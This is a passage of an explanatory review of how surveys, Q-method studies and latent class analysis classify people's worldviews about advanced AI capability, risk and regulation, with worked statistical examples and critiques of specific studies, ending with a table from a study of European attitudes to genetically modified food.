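# The distinct worldviews people hold about advanced AI risk: what surveys and Q studies have found

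## Beliefs about AI capability, risk and remedy, and what makes them a worldview

People disagree about how capable advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will become, how dangerous it will be, and what governments and companies should do about it. Researchers have tried to build typologies, which sort experts and members of the public into a few named groups by their answers to these questions. Most of this research uses either Q method, in which people rank statements on a fixed grid, or latent class analysis, a statistical model that assigns survey respondents to a small number of unobserved groups.

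Beliefs about capability concern what AI will be able to do, and when. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) describes one such belief, that AI will automate a large share of human tasks but will not fundamentally reshape civilisation. Other people expect that within a few years there will be artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work.

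Beliefs about risk concern the harm AI may do, from false information and lost jobs to existential risk, which means human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025 and found that respondents saw both risks and benefits in AI.

Beliefs about remedy concern the right response to AI, such as regulation, a pause, or no interference at all. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 US adults to test whether perceived risk and trust predict support for regulating AI. A worldview links beliefs more broadly. It is a set of beliefs about AI's capability, its risks and the right remedies that people tend to hold together, so that knowing one helps to predict the others.

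### What holds beliefs together

The political scientist Philip Converse gave this idea its standard form in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964). He called the bond between beliefs "constraint" and gave the term two meanings, both matters of degree. Static constraint is how well an observer who knows one of a person's attitudes could predict the others. For instance, an American who opposed expanding Social Security probably also opposed nationalising industry. Dynamic constraint is the probability that a change in one belief would force a change in another.

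Little of the constraint between beliefs comes from logic. Converse noted that Americans who favoured more government welfare services also tended to be more insistent on cutting taxes. Most combinations of beliefs about AI are logically consistent. A person can expect AGI soon and fear little from it, or expect AI to stay mediocre and want strict rules because mediocre systems make mistakes.

Converse thought the main sources of constraint were social. A few people work out a system of ideas, which then spreads in "packages", so followers learn which beliefs go together without necessarily learning why. Constraint therefore depends on information reaching people, and beliefs that are closely connected among politicians may be barely connected among their voters. For example, a legislator known for cutting taxes will probably oppose new welfare spending, but someone who voted for that legislator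 because of the tax cuts may well support it or have no opinion.

Attitudes that go together at one time (static constraint) do not necessarily change together (dynamic constraint). In survey experiments with members of the public and political elites, Coppock and Green (2022) changed one attitude and found that related attitudes did not necessarily change too, even among respondents whose attitudes were consistent to begin with. They suggest that elites may keep their opinions consistent partly because others criticize them for inconsistency. So a worldview about AI, in the sense used here, is a basis for predicting what a person believes now, but not for predicting that someone who revises a forecast of AI's capability will also revise a policy view.

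### Belief clusters and groups of people

A belief cluster is a set of statements whose answers correlate across people. Finding one does not show that the respondents fall into groups whose members have similar patterns of answers across all the statements.

Suppose six people in each of two towns rate three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): AI will soon match human experts, AI could cause a catastrophe, and governments should slow AI development. The answers below are invented.

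| Respondent | Town A: capability, risk, remedy | Town A total | Town B: capability, risk, remedy | Town B total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1, 1, 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 1 | 5 | 1, 2, 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 3 | 8 | 2, 1, 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 4, 3, 3 | 10 | 4, 5, 5 | 14 |
| 5 | 4, 4, 5 | 13 | 5, 4, 5 | 14 |
| 6 | 5, 5, 5 | 15 | 5, 5, 4 | 14 |

The statements form a belief cluster in both towns. Every pair of statements correlates at 0.89 in Town B, and the three correlations in Town A are 0.87, 0.91 and 0.95. But only Town B contains two groups of people. In Town A, people differ by degree along a continuous scale, or dimension, so any dividing line is arbitrary. A line down the middle would separate respondents 3 and 4, whose totals differ by two points, but keep respondents 2 and 3 together, whose totals differ by three.

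Two beliefs can also be uncorrelated in a population that contains sharply distinct types of people. If a town had four equally large groups, one for each combination of high or low expected AI capability with high or low expected danger, the two expectations would be uncorrelated across the town.

Averages can also mislead, because a pattern in average opinion may not describe any one person's views. For *Integrating sociological and psychological approaches to public perceptions of environmental risks*, Marris, Langford and O'Riordan (1996) asked 131 people in Norfolk, England, to judge thirteen hazards. When they averaged the answers for each hazard, ratings of how little the exposed people knew about it correlated strongly with ratings of how many injuries it caused. When they compared individuals, the correlation disappeared for all thirteen hazards.

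### Cultural theory and its critics

The idea that worldviews shape what people fear is older than the debate about AI. It comes mainly from the cultural theory of risk, which the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky set out in *Risk and Culture* in 1982. The worldviews in this theory are outlooks on how society should be organised, not on technology, and "cultural worldviews" is the clearer name for them.

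The theory describes societies on two dimensions. "Group" is how far people depend on one another and act collectively, and "grid" is how far rank and fixed roles govern their lives. Combining the two gives four worldviews: hierarchist, egalitarian, individualist and fatalist. The central claim, according to Kahan's *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, is that people notice dangers when recognizing them would support the social order they prefer. Individualists play down environmental hazards because admitting them would justify restrictions on commerce. Hierarchists take the same warnings as an accusation against the people in charge. Egalitarians readily believe the warnings because they already distrust industry as a source of inequality.

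Karl Dake, Wildavsky's doctoral student, made this measurable. He used surveys of San Francisco and Oakland residents to build separate scales for hierarchy, individualism and egalitarianism. In work published in 1990 and 1991, he reported that people's scores on these scales correlated with their concerns about society.

The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg replied that the correlations were real but mostly trivial, and concluded that "Cultural Theory simply is wrong". For *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception* (1998), he gave Dake's three original scales to 141 members of a church organisation in Fresno, California, and found much the same pattern of correlations. The share of variation between people that a correlation explains is its square, so a correlation of 0.3 explains 9%. Together, the three scales explained on average 9.3% of the variation in 36 concerns about society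 and 3.4% of the variation in ratings of 51 risks.

Sjöberg's own alternative did far better, explaining 47.9% of the variation in risk ratings, and adding Dake's scales raised this only to 48.7%. But this comparison is weaker evidence against Dake's scales than it looks, and the 3.4% is more informative, because one of Sjöberg's predictors was a person's average rating of all the other risks. People who rate other risks highly can be expected to rate any given risk highly too.

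Defenders of the theory had reported equally weak correlations and drawn a different conclusion. Marris and colleagues derived 25 predictions from cultural theory, and 18 came out as expected. They found 77 statistically significant correlations out of 260, where chance would have produced about 13. But the strongest correlation was 0.34, which explains 11% of the variation. Peters and Slovic (1996), in *The Role of Affect and Worldviews as Orienting Dispositions*, called cultural worldviews and emotional imagery highly predictive of how people see nuclear power. Sjöberg answered that their egalitarian scale explained on average 3.6% of the variation in concerns. Neither side disputes that cultural worldviews push opinion in roughly the predicted directions, but they disagree about how much variation a theory must explain to be worth keeping.

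Kahan makes two arguments in reply. The first is that Dake's scales were poor instruments, because their items correlated only weakly with one another and a person could score as both a hierarchist and an egalitarian. He and his collaborators replaced them with two continuous scales, one from hierarchy to egalitarianism and one from individualism to communitarianism. Better measurement alone does not answer the objection, since Sjöberg had calculated that correcting for unreliable scales would raise the share of variance explained only from 5% to 7%.

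The other, stronger part of the reply is an experiment. Kahan's team asked about 1,850 Americans about nanotechnology, a subject of which some 80% of the public had heard little or nothing. Without further information, people with opposed cultural worldviews judged its risks similarly. After reading the same balanced account of risks and benefits, they split. The team estimated from a statistical model that 86% of hierarchical individualists and 23% of egalitarian communitarians then saw more benefit than risk. A person's cultural worldview may therefore be a good predictor of which way their opinion of an unfamiliar technology will move, even if it predicts little about their present opinion.

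Later work has not shown that Kahan was right. Johnson, Swedlow and Mayorga (2020) compared questions from both traditions and found that they fitted the statistical models poorly and predicted risk perceptions only modestly. The results were somewhat better among people with high political knowledge, as Converse would have expected.

Researchers have since applied the theory to AI. In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,524 US adults and 425 students in an online computer science master's programme. They found that individualism, egalitarianism, general risk aversion and scepticism about technology were important drivers of attitudes to AI, though their model assumed that values shape views of AI and never the reverse. They also found that expected benefit influenced support for using AI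 but not support for governing it, which suggests that people's beliefs about AI's consequences do not always determine which remedies they support.

### Divisions that commentators have proposed

Commentators usually base their typologies on what prominent people write and say. Prospect, a British magazine, described the 2023 struggle on OpenAI's board as a clash between "doomers", who think AI could destroy humanity, and "accelerationists", who oppose them. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* describes three camps, and separates people worried about far-future dangers from people alarmed by what chatbots and deepfake generators do today. Amadori and colleagues, who work at the campaign group ControlAI and the AI company Conjecture, also describe three camps, but divide them differently. One of their doctrines holds that whoever first builds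 sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming strategic superiority, a belief with no obvious place in the other two typologies.

These divisions are hypotheses, because reading texts can show that a position exists but not how many people hold it, or whether those who accept one part of it accept the rest. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are blurred and that many experts hedge between positions. *Views on AI Aren't Binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) goes further, calling the familiar opposition between "AI Ethics" and "AI Safety" a false binary and drawing the same lesson for accelerationist and cautious stances.

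Converse would expect beliefs to be most closely linked among the people whose texts get read, so a division that fits them may be a poor description of the public. There is some sign of this. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison concluded from their 2025 survey that AI is not a polarised issue in the United States, which is hard to reconcile with a public split between doomers and accelerationists.

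### What a typology has to pass

To be more than a convenient description, a typology must reappear in new samples and with different questions, predict something other than the answers used to build it, outperform a simple scale, and hold up over time.

It matters whether groups reappear in other studies, because researchers choose the questions and their choice can create the groups. Marris and colleagues added and removed items until they obtained four fairly distinct clusters that still fitted cultural theory. That is a reasonable way to build a questionnaire, but it means the clusters are not independent evidence for the theory. Reappearance alone is also not enough, since Dake's correlations reappeared in Fresno about fifteen years later but were still weak.

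Testing whether a typology predicts something outside itself guards against circularity. Kahan's list of Dake's egalitarian items includes the statement that racial injustice is a very serious problem. Racial injustice is also among the concerns that Sjöberg found the scales explained best, so part of even his 9.3% may come from asking nearly the same question twice. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) offers a cleaner example. It sorted 5,255 US adults into four classes by their views of AI's risks and found that the classes also differed in their worries about speeding, drunk driving and other local road hazards.

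But in that study worry about road hazards generally rose with concern about AI, and a single concern score could produce the same result. Named groups are useful only if they predict better than such a score, as they would in a population where some people expect powerful AI and fear it while others expect it and welcome it. Cultural theory has never settled whether its own types work better than continuous scores. Some of its proponents insist that only four or five ways of life are viable, while Kahan treats group and grid as continuous and knows of no one who has tested the stricter claim. In the Norfolk data, only 14% of respondents scored above the midpoint on exactly one of the four cultural worldviews, which does not support that claim.

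A worldview can last in the sense that the same groups turn up in the population years later, or in the sense that the same person stays in the same group. The groups can persist even if individuals move between them. The anthropologist Steve Rayner argued that cultural worldviews belong to institutions, and that people adopt and drop them as they move between settings. Kahan doubted this, and proposed moving people at random between settings to see whether their perceptions of risk changed. He knew of no one who had run the experiment. Surveys that question different people each year cannot show whether individuals change groups, which requires repeated interviews with the same respondents.

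## Q method and what it has found about technologies

Researchers can correlate survey questions across people to find which beliefs tend to go together. In 1935 the British psychologist William Stephenson proposed correlating people instead. His proposal grew into Q method, in which every participant ranks the same statements on a fixed grid. The researcher then looks for participants whose completed rankings, called Q-sorts, are similar. These participants share a viewpoint in the sense that they put roughly the same statements at the top and the same ones at the bottom.

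### Choosing the statements and the participants

A Q study starts from the "concourse", the whole range of things people say about a subject. In *Exploring university physical education teachers' artificial intelligence use intention profiles*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how physical education teachers at Chinese universities see AI. They collected 90 candidate statements from research papers, policy documents and interviews with five experts. They then removed or rewrote those that were repetitive, vague or made two claims at once, and tried out the rest on ten teachers. The final set had 42 statements.

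Participants can express only what the statements allow, so flaws in the statements affect the results. *Safety, privacy, or both* (Ezzeddine, Bayerl and Gibson, 2023) used only nine statements to ask people about police use of AI, and some combined more than one claim. One was that police may monitor a person's behaviour online, but not offline, to protect against terrorism and cybercrime. A participant might reject that statement because they oppose all monitoring or because they accept offline monitoring too.

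Researchers choose a small number of participants for the variety of their views rather than at random. Feili, Rajabi Shabankareh and colleagues (2026) used 11 people in *Typology of civil engineers’ mental model about artificial intelligence*. They argue that four to six people are enough to define a viewpoint, and that a study should have fewer participants than statements, usually one participant for every three statements.

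Participants sort the statements in stages. In Sun and colleagues' study, teachers first made three piles (agree, neutral and disagree), then spread the statements over a grid from −5 to +5 and explained their most extreme choices in writing. A fixed grid makes people weigh statements against one another, which ordinary rating scales do not. But because every sort has the same average and spread, Q method cannot measure how strongly a person agrees overall. Someone mildly uneasy about every use of AI and someone alarmed by every use will produce identical sorts if they rank their worries in the same order.

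### A worked example

Suppose four people sort nine statements about advanced AI into a grid from −2 to +2 whose five columns hold 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 statements. This small grid allows 15,120 different sorts.

| Statement | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI could cause human extinction | +2 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2. Companies should pay for harm their AI causes | +1 | +2 | +2 | +1 |
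| 3. Governments should pause the most powerful AI | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 4. AI will widen the gap between rich and poor | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. AI will speed up medical research | 0 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| 6. AI will match human experts within ten years | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 7. AI will create more jobs than it destroys | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| 8. AI will remain a tool that people control | −1 | −2 | +1 | 0 |
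| 9. AI companies can police themselves | −2 | −1 | −2 | −2 |

To compare two sorts, take the difference between the two scores for each statement, square it, and add up the squares. If D is the total, the correlation between the sorts is

r = 1 − D/24.

The 24 comes from the grid, which makes the squares of the nine scores in any sort add up to 12, or 24 for two sorts. D equals 24 minus twice the sum of the products of the paired scores, and the correlation is that sum of products divided by 12. D therefore ranges from 0 for identical sorts (r = 1) to 48 for exact opposites (r = −1).

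Ana and Ben differ by one point on six statements, so D = 6 and r = 0.75. Carla and Dev also correlate at 0.75. Ana and Carla differ by three points on extinction, two on whether AI will remain a tool, and one on five other statements, so D = 9 + 4 + 5 = 18 and r = 0.25. The other three pairs across the two camps also correlate at 0.25. These cross-camp correlations are positive because all four people want companies to pay for harm and none trusts companies to police themselves.

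The next step is factor analysis. A factor is a pattern of ranking that sums up what several sorts have in common, and a person's "loading" is the correlation between their own sort and that pattern. Under principal component analysis, one standard technique, all four people load at 0.75 on the first factor, which explains 56% of the variation between statements in the four sorts. The second factor explains another 31%, with Ana and Ben loading at +0.56 and Carla and Dev at −0.56. A factor's eigenvalue is the sum of its squared loadings, here 2.25 for the first factor and 1.25 for the second. Many researchers keep only factors with eigenvalues above 1, because a smaller factor explains less variation than a single person's sort contributes.

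Researchers then usually rotate the factors, which redistributes the explained variation without changing its total. Varimax, the most common rotation, pushes high loadings higher and low ones lower. After Varimax, Ana and Ben load at 0.93 on one factor and 0.14 on the other, and Carla and Dev do the reverse. Each factor now explains 44% of the variation. The same sorts can therefore be described equally well as one shared outlook with a disagreement within it (before rotation) or as two separate viewpoints (after rotation).

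To interpret a factor, researchers average the sorts of the people who load on it, giving more weight to higher loadings. Ana and Ben average +1.5 on the statement about extinction and −1.5 on the one about AI remaining a tool, while Carla and Dev average −0.5 and +0.5. If these gaps are statistically significant, the two are "distinguishing statements". The statement about making companies pay averages +1.5 in both pairs, so it is a "consensus statement". Researchers read these scores alongside the participants' explanations and name each viewpoint.

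### What Q studies of AI have found

Ezzeddine and colleagues used exactly this grid, so the same formula works on their results. They interviewed 43 people in three countries and reported five viewpoints:

- **Privacy First** (10 people) approved of falsifying personal information online, even if this made police systems less accurate.
- **Safety First** (7 people) accepted online monitoring and strongly opposed destroying facial-recognition cameras.
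- **Protective AI** (10 people) valued AI most for discouraging aggression in crowds.
- **Not Me** (6 people) wanted the security but preferred that it not depend on their own data.
- **Anti-surveillance** (9 people) alone approved of destroying cameras that lead to biased over-policing.

The typical sorts for Privacy First and Safety First have D = 32, so they correlate at −0.33. Half of D comes from the compound statement about online and offline monitoring, which Privacy First put at −2 and Safety First at +2. One Privacy First participant said they saw no difference between online and offline surveillance, which helps clarify what the −2 meant. Safety First and Protective AI are much closer, scoring six of the nine statements identically and correlating at 0.42. All five groups favoured asking family and friends not to post pictures of them.

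The five factors explained 79% of the variance, which is unimpressive with only nine statements. Scores on the grid always add up to zero, so sorts can differ in only eight independent directions. The five largest of these must explain at least 62.5% of the variance, whatever people think. A rough calculation suggests that five factors would have explained about 80% even if all 43 participants had sorted at random.

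It also means little that 42 of the 43 people fitted one of the viewpoints. Under a common rule, a loading is significant at the 1% level if it exceeds 2.58 divided by the square root of the number of statements, which is 0.86 for nine statements. Ezzeddine and colleagues used 0.39, which is what the rule gives for 43, their number of participants. If the five factors explain a person's sort as well as they explain the average sort, that person must load at about 0.40 or more on at least one factor, so nearly everyone was bound to qualify. The best evidence for these viewpoints is therefore what people said in their interviews.

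Sun and colleagues' study is statistically much stronger. Sorts of 42 statements can differ in 41 directions, yet four factors explained 81% of the variance (36%, 28%, 10% and 7%). Of the 45 teachers, 42 each loaded on only one factor, and the other three loaded on more than one. The largest group, of 15, saw AI as a practical assistant that saves time on routine work such as fitness-test data. Another 13 accepted AI as a supporting tool but thought teaching movement depends on physical demonstration and judgment in the moment. Seven valued AI for their research but had little use for it in class. The last seven expected AI to bring information overload, unfair assessment and extra work.

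Sun and colleagues point out that these four profiles do not fall neatly on a scale from acceptance to resistance. The research group ranked AI help with research design at +5 and help with analysing students' movements at −4, a contrast that one overall score for acceptance would hide. However, the article treats statement 36 as a claim about extra workload when describing the first group and as a claim about teachers' authority when describing the third, so some of the finer differences between the profiles are unreliable.

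At one university in Qatar, 43 graduate students and faculty members sorted 35 statements about what mattered to their own readiness to use AI in research. *Understanding Researchers’ AI Readiness in a Higher Education Context* (2024) reports five factors but six viewpoints (a "5 + 1" solution), because people on the fourth factor loaded in opposite directions. One side put professional judgment in using AI at +5 and the other at −5.

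Sixteen of the Qatar participants stressed teaching themselves technical skills, eight stressed ethics and three combined the two. Six people in total held the other three viewpoints, and ten participants fitted none of the six viewpoints. The five factors explained 51% of the variance. The researchers preferred five factors to four partly because four explained only 45%, but that is a weak reason because adding a factor can only increase the variance explained.

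The participants' comments also show how easily a researcher could misread a ranking. One graduate student in Qatar thought training in the ethical use of AI was important but had received none, and the student's group ranked such training at −4. A low score could therefore mean either "my university does not provide this" or "this does not matter to me".

| Study | Participants | Statements | Viewpoints | Variance explained | People with no single viewpoint |
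|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ezzeddine and colleagues | 43 | 9 | 5 | 79% | 1 |
| *Understanding Researchers’ AI Readiness in a Higher Education Context* | 43 | 35 | 6 | 51% | 10 |
| Sun and colleagues | 45 | 42 | 4 | 81% | 3 |

All three studies break the rule that participants should be fewer than statements, though Sun and colleagues only narrowly.

Smaller studies have found similar divisions. In a study by Feili and colleagues, 11 civil engineers sorted 31 statements and fell into three types. The "hopeful-concerned" worried about ethics and jobs, the "black-box thinkers" wanted to know how the systems work, and the "results-oriented" cared about economic returns. *Examining Student Teachers’ Agency in an AI-Supported Learning Environment* (Chaaban, Jung and colleagues, 2025) found three viewpoints in 22 sorts by student teachers who had used a chatbot on their course. In another study,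 20 people with a stake in food and farming, including farmers, journalists and health professionals, ranked 30 statements about AI and split into sceptics, critical adopters, environmentalists and optimists. All four groups worried about unequal access to the technology.

In several of these studies, one group values AI for its practical results and another worries about ethics or about how it works. These viewpoints may be similar across studies mostly in name, because each team wrote its own statements and nobody gave one team's set to another team's participants.

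### The missing study of advanced AI

A search found no Q studies of superintelligence, existential risk from AI or the governance of advanced AI. The existing studies deal with AI as a tool in a particular job or service, so the viewpoints above are narrower than worldviews. For example, a physical education teacher who welcomes AI's help with fitness data might expect AGI in three years or not at all.

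Nothing about the method rules out such a study. Researchers have applied it to policy disputes for years, and have also used it to study organ donation and the legalisation of marijuana. *Evaluation of Environmental Policy with Q-Methodology* (Lovett, Takshe and Kamkar, 2021) covers its use on environmental questions.

For advanced AI, the available classifications of worldviews come from published texts. Amadori and colleagues divide them into doctrines. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares accelerationists, critical AI scholars and people who warn of existential risk. Its sources include *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. The three groups were chosen at the start because they assess risk differently, so the comparison could not have shown that people divide in some other way. A Q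 study could give the same participants a mix of statements from all three groups. It would then show if someone ranked both human extinction and present-day discrimination at the top, a combination that the texts keep separate.

### Would the same viewpoints appear again?

The most direct way to check a Q-sort is to ask the same person to repeat it. The police, Qatar and physical education studies each took one sort per person, so they cannot show how much of a sort reflects passing mood or guesswork. Q software commonly uses an assumed correlation of 0.80 between a person's first and repeat sorts. The reliability it reports for a factor then depends only on how many people define that factor, so any factor defined by seven people gets 0.97, even if they sorted carelessly.

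Another check is to leave out one participant at a time and see whether the factors change. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, did this with 35 people from 22 countries who had sorted 140 statements about moral values. The three factors barely changed, with average correlations of 0.997, 0.981 and 0.950 between the original and recalculated versions. The least stable factor was defined by only five people. These results show that no single participant created the viewpoints, but not that the same 35 people would sort the statements the same way a month later, or that 35 others would produce the same three factors.

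Rotation is a further source of doubt. *Impact of factor rotation on Q-methodology analysis* (Akhtar-Danesh, 2023) reanalysed the sorts of 40 people who had ranked 19 statements about legalising marijuana. Without rotation, 22 people loaded on the first factor, compared with 13 after Varimax rotation, 10 after Equamax and 20 after Quartimax. The distinguishing statements, which researchers rely on to name a viewpoint, changed too. The first factor had five before rotation, and only three of them reappeared after Varimax. The unrotated and Quartimax versions of the factor had only two distinguishing statements in common, even though they correlated at 0.95.

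Those comparisons overstate the practical danger because most of them are with unrotated factors, which researchers seldom interpret. The Varimax and Equamax factors matched almost perfectly, at 0.99. It matters more whether the rotation allows for a general factor, an outlook that most participants share. Varimax tends to break up such a factor even if it is real, as it did with Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev, while Quartimax may produce one that does not exist. Sun and colleagues used Varimax, so their finding that teachers do not fall on a single line would be more convincing if they had also reported the unrotated factors.

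Some researchers rotate factors by hand. *Patterns of Sociotechnical Design Preferences of Chatbots for Intergenerational Collaborative Innovation* (2022) describes this as a matter of judgment, aimed at "an interesting and interpretable solution". The study also used two methods of extracting factors, with the intention of keeping whichever gave more insight. That may be sensible when exploring a subject, but picking the most interesting of several solutions gives weaker evidence that it would come up again.

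### The dispute over validity

In *Overly ambitious*, Kampen and Tamás (2014) reviewed how Q method is supposed to be used and how researchers use it in practice. They concluded that it does not provide the promised insight into human subjectivity, and that its users do not adequately address threats to the validity of the more modest claims it could support.

In their 2015 reply, *Overly ambitious critics and the Medici Effect*, Steven Brown, Stentor Danielson and Job van Exel accused the critics of never having tried Q method to see whether their abstract objections held up in practice. The title alludes to the story that members of Galileo's circle of patrons would not look through his telescope. Their complaint about how the critics worked is fair, but it does not answer the objections, because trying a method does not reveal whether its results are valid.

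Kampen and Tamás argued that a Q study cannot find more factors than it has statements. Brown and his co-authors replied that they had never come across this argument, and that the data in Q method lie in the relationships between statements as well as in the individual responses. Kampen and Tamás are right about the arithmetic. With a fixed grid, the limit is one lower than the number of statements, because the other scores determine the last one. This limit matters a great deal for a study with nine statements and five factors, though hardly at all for one with 42 statements and four factors.

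Defenders of the method also argue that ordinary standards of validity do not apply, because a person's ranking of their own opinions cannot be right or wrong. That is reasonable for one person's ranking, but the claim that ten people share a viewpoint called Privacy First can be wrong if the resemblance is due to chance, ambiguous statements or the choice of rotation.

Several of these problems have remedies. Zheng and colleagues used parallel analysis to help decide how many factors to keep. This method compares each factor with those that random data would produce. It is a stricter test than requiring an eigenvalue above 1, and the police study should have used it. Researchers could address much of the rest by using more statements, having some participants sort them a second time, and reporting results under more than one rotation. Kampen and Tamás's objections are therefore better reasons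 to distrust particular studies than to abandon Q method.

### Why Q cannot show how common a viewpoint is

Q method is best at showing that a viewpoint exists. Two random sorts of 42 statements correlate between −0.3 and +0.3 about 95% of the time. If several teachers who have not consulted one another produce sorts that correlate much more strongly than that, chance is a poor explanation. With nine statements, the range is about −0.7 to +0.7, so a close match between two people is much weaker evidence of a shared viewpoint.

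The number of people who share a viewpoint within a study depends on whom the researchers invited. Ezzeddine and colleagues recruited young women in Germany, people with cybersecurity experience in the Netherlands and people with a migration background in the UK. In their breakdown by country, none of the 16 Dutch participants are in Safety First, although the article says every viewpoint included people from all three countries. If they had recruited Dutch pensioners instead, Safety First might have been the largest group. *Views on deceased organ donation in the Netherlands* notes that a study with purposely chosen participants can explore the variety of views in a population but not the proportion who hold each one.

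The percentage of variance a factor explains describes the sorts in the study, though it is easily mistaken for the share of a population that holds the viewpoint. Sun and colleagues' first factor explained 36% of the variance, and 15 of the 45 teachers (33%) defined it. Neither figure estimates how many Chinese physical education teachers see AI as a practical assistant, and Sun and colleagues warn against reading the profiles that way. If a researcher added ten people like Carla and Dev to the worked example, their viewpoint would explain far more of the variance, but opinion in the population would not have changed.

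If a Q study doesn't find a viewpoint, that is only weak evidence that nobody holds it. The researchers may not have invited anyone who does, or may not have included a statement that expresses it. To estimate how common each viewpoint is, researchers need a representative sample and a method such as latent class analysis.

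## Latent class analysis and the segments found for earlier technologies

Researchers use latent class analysis (LCA) to identify unobserved groups, called latent classes, from ordinary survey answers. They use the answers to certain questions, called indicators, to estimate the size of each class and how its members tend to respond.

The model therefore has two kinds of unknown numbers: the share of people in each class, and the probability that members of each class give each answer to each indicator. Its main assumption is local independence, which means that within a class, knowing a person's answer to one indicator doesn't help predict their other answers. Suppose people who worry about AI also tend to support regulating it. Under local independence, this correlation exists only because one class usually says yes to both questions and another usually says no to both.

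For someone in a given class, the probability of a whole set of answers is then the product of the separate probabilities. Averaging over the classes, weighted by their size, gives the probability for a person picked at random:

P(y₁, …, y_J) = Σ_c π_c × P(y₁ | c) × … × P(y_J | c)

Here y₁ to y_J are the answers to the J indicators, π_c is the share of people in class c, P(y_j | c) is the probability that a member of class c gives answer y_j, and Σ_c is the sum over all classes.

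### Two classes and three questions

Suppose 40% of people belong to one class and 60% to another, and a survey asks three yes/no questions about the dangers of AI. Members of the first class answer "yes" to each question with probability 0.9, and members of the second with probability 0.2.

The probability that a person belongs to the first class and answers yes, yes, no is 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0324. For the second class it is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0192. A person who gives these answers therefore belongs to the first class with probability 0.0324/(0.0324 + 0.0192), or about 63%.

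| Number of "yes" answers | Share of all people | Probability of belonging to the first class |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29.6% | 98.4% |
| 2 | 15.5% | 62.8% |
| 1 | 24.1% | 4.5% |
| 0 | 30.8% | 0.1% |

Across the whole population, any two of the questions correlate at 0.47, although within each class they do not correlate at all.

If a researcher assigns everyone to the class they more likely belong to, about 7% of people end up in the wrong one, and the first class appears to hold 45% of people instead of 40%. Such errors bias any later comparison between the classes. In their study of AI and road safety, Rafe and colleagues therefore used the Bolck–Croon–Hagenaars method, which corrects for the uncertainty about which class each person belongs to.

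In this example, the class a person is assigned to depends only on how many times they say yes. Each "yes" multiplies the odds of belonging to the first class by 4.5, and each "no" divides them by 8. With two classes, LCA always sorts people by a weighted score with a cut-off. It needs three or more classes to pick out people whose combination of answers is unusual, such as those who expect both great benefit and great harm.

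Three yes/no questions are also too few to test the two-class model. They produce eight possible answer patterns, but only seven of the patterns' shares can vary independently because all eight must add up to 100%. The model has seven unknowns (one class share and six answer probabilities), so estimating them leaves no data to test its fit.

### Choosing the number of classes

Researchers do not know the shares and probabilities in advance. Software starts from a guess, works out each respondent's probability of belonging to each class, re-estimates the classes from those probabilities, and repeats until the fit stops improving. Different starting guesses can lead to different answers, so careful researchers run the procedure many times. They also have to tell the software how many classes to look for, and they usually compare several numbers using some of these criteria:

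- **BIC**, the Bayesian information criterion, equals k ln N − 2 ln L, where k is the number of unknowns in the model, N is the number of respondents and L is the likelihood (how probable the model makes the observed answers). Adding classes improves the fit but raises k. Lower is better.
- **Likelihood-ratio tests** ask whether one more class improves the fit by more than chance would. The textbook version of the test gives wrong significance levels here. Researchers can instead simulate many datasets from the smaller model and see how much an extra class improves the fit when it isn't really there.
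- **Entropy** runs from 0 to 1 and measures how clearly the model sorts people. It is about 0.75 in the example above.
- **Class size** matters because a very small class may reflect a few odd respondents, and is hard to study.
- **Interpretability** means that the classes make sense to the researcher.

These criteria often disagree. Milfont, Athy and Sibley (2023), in *Climate change profiles of New Zealanders over time*, analysed 34,733 people's responses to three statements: that climate change is real, that humans cause it, and that the respondent is deeply concerned about it. They used latent profile analysis, a version of LCA for numerical answers. Adding a sixth class improved the BIC's fit term by about 61,700 and raised its penalty by only about 146. They still chose five classes, mainly because the sixth was very small, with 2.1% of respondents in one year and 3.7% in the next.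 But 2.1% of this sample is over 700 people, and the smallest class in the five-class model was not much larger, at 3.7% and 4.5%.

They also wrongly took an entropy of 0.98 to mean that the model had classified 98% of people correctly. In the two-class example, entropy is 0.75, but the model puts 93% of people in the right class.

Researchers first influence the results when they choose the indicators. If two questions are nearly the same, their answers will correlate even within a class, which violates the assumption of local independence. Adding a class can then improve the fit, even though that class exists only because of the wording. With thousands of respondents, the BIC may keep falling as classes are added, so the researcher has to decide where to stop.

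### Genetically modified food

An influential typology from the earlier dispute over genetically modified (GM) food was built without LCA. In *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception*, Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004) suspected that Europeans opposed GM food because they saw no benefit in it. Many experts in the 1990s had thought Europeans were misjudging its risks. In group discussions across ten countries, people had asked why anyone should modify food when the shops were already full of it.

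The team tested the idea on a 1999 survey of about 1,000 people in each of 17 European countries. They grouped respondents by whether they agreed or disagreed with each of two statements: that GM food will benefit many people, and that it poses no risk to future generations. The percentages in brackets are the share of each group that thought GM food should be encouraged.

| | Sees a risk | Sees no risk |
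|---|---|---|
| **Sees a benefit** | Trade-off: 18% (52%) | Relaxed: 14% (81%) |
| **Sees no benefit** | Sceptical: 62% (17%) | Uninterested: 6% (27%) |

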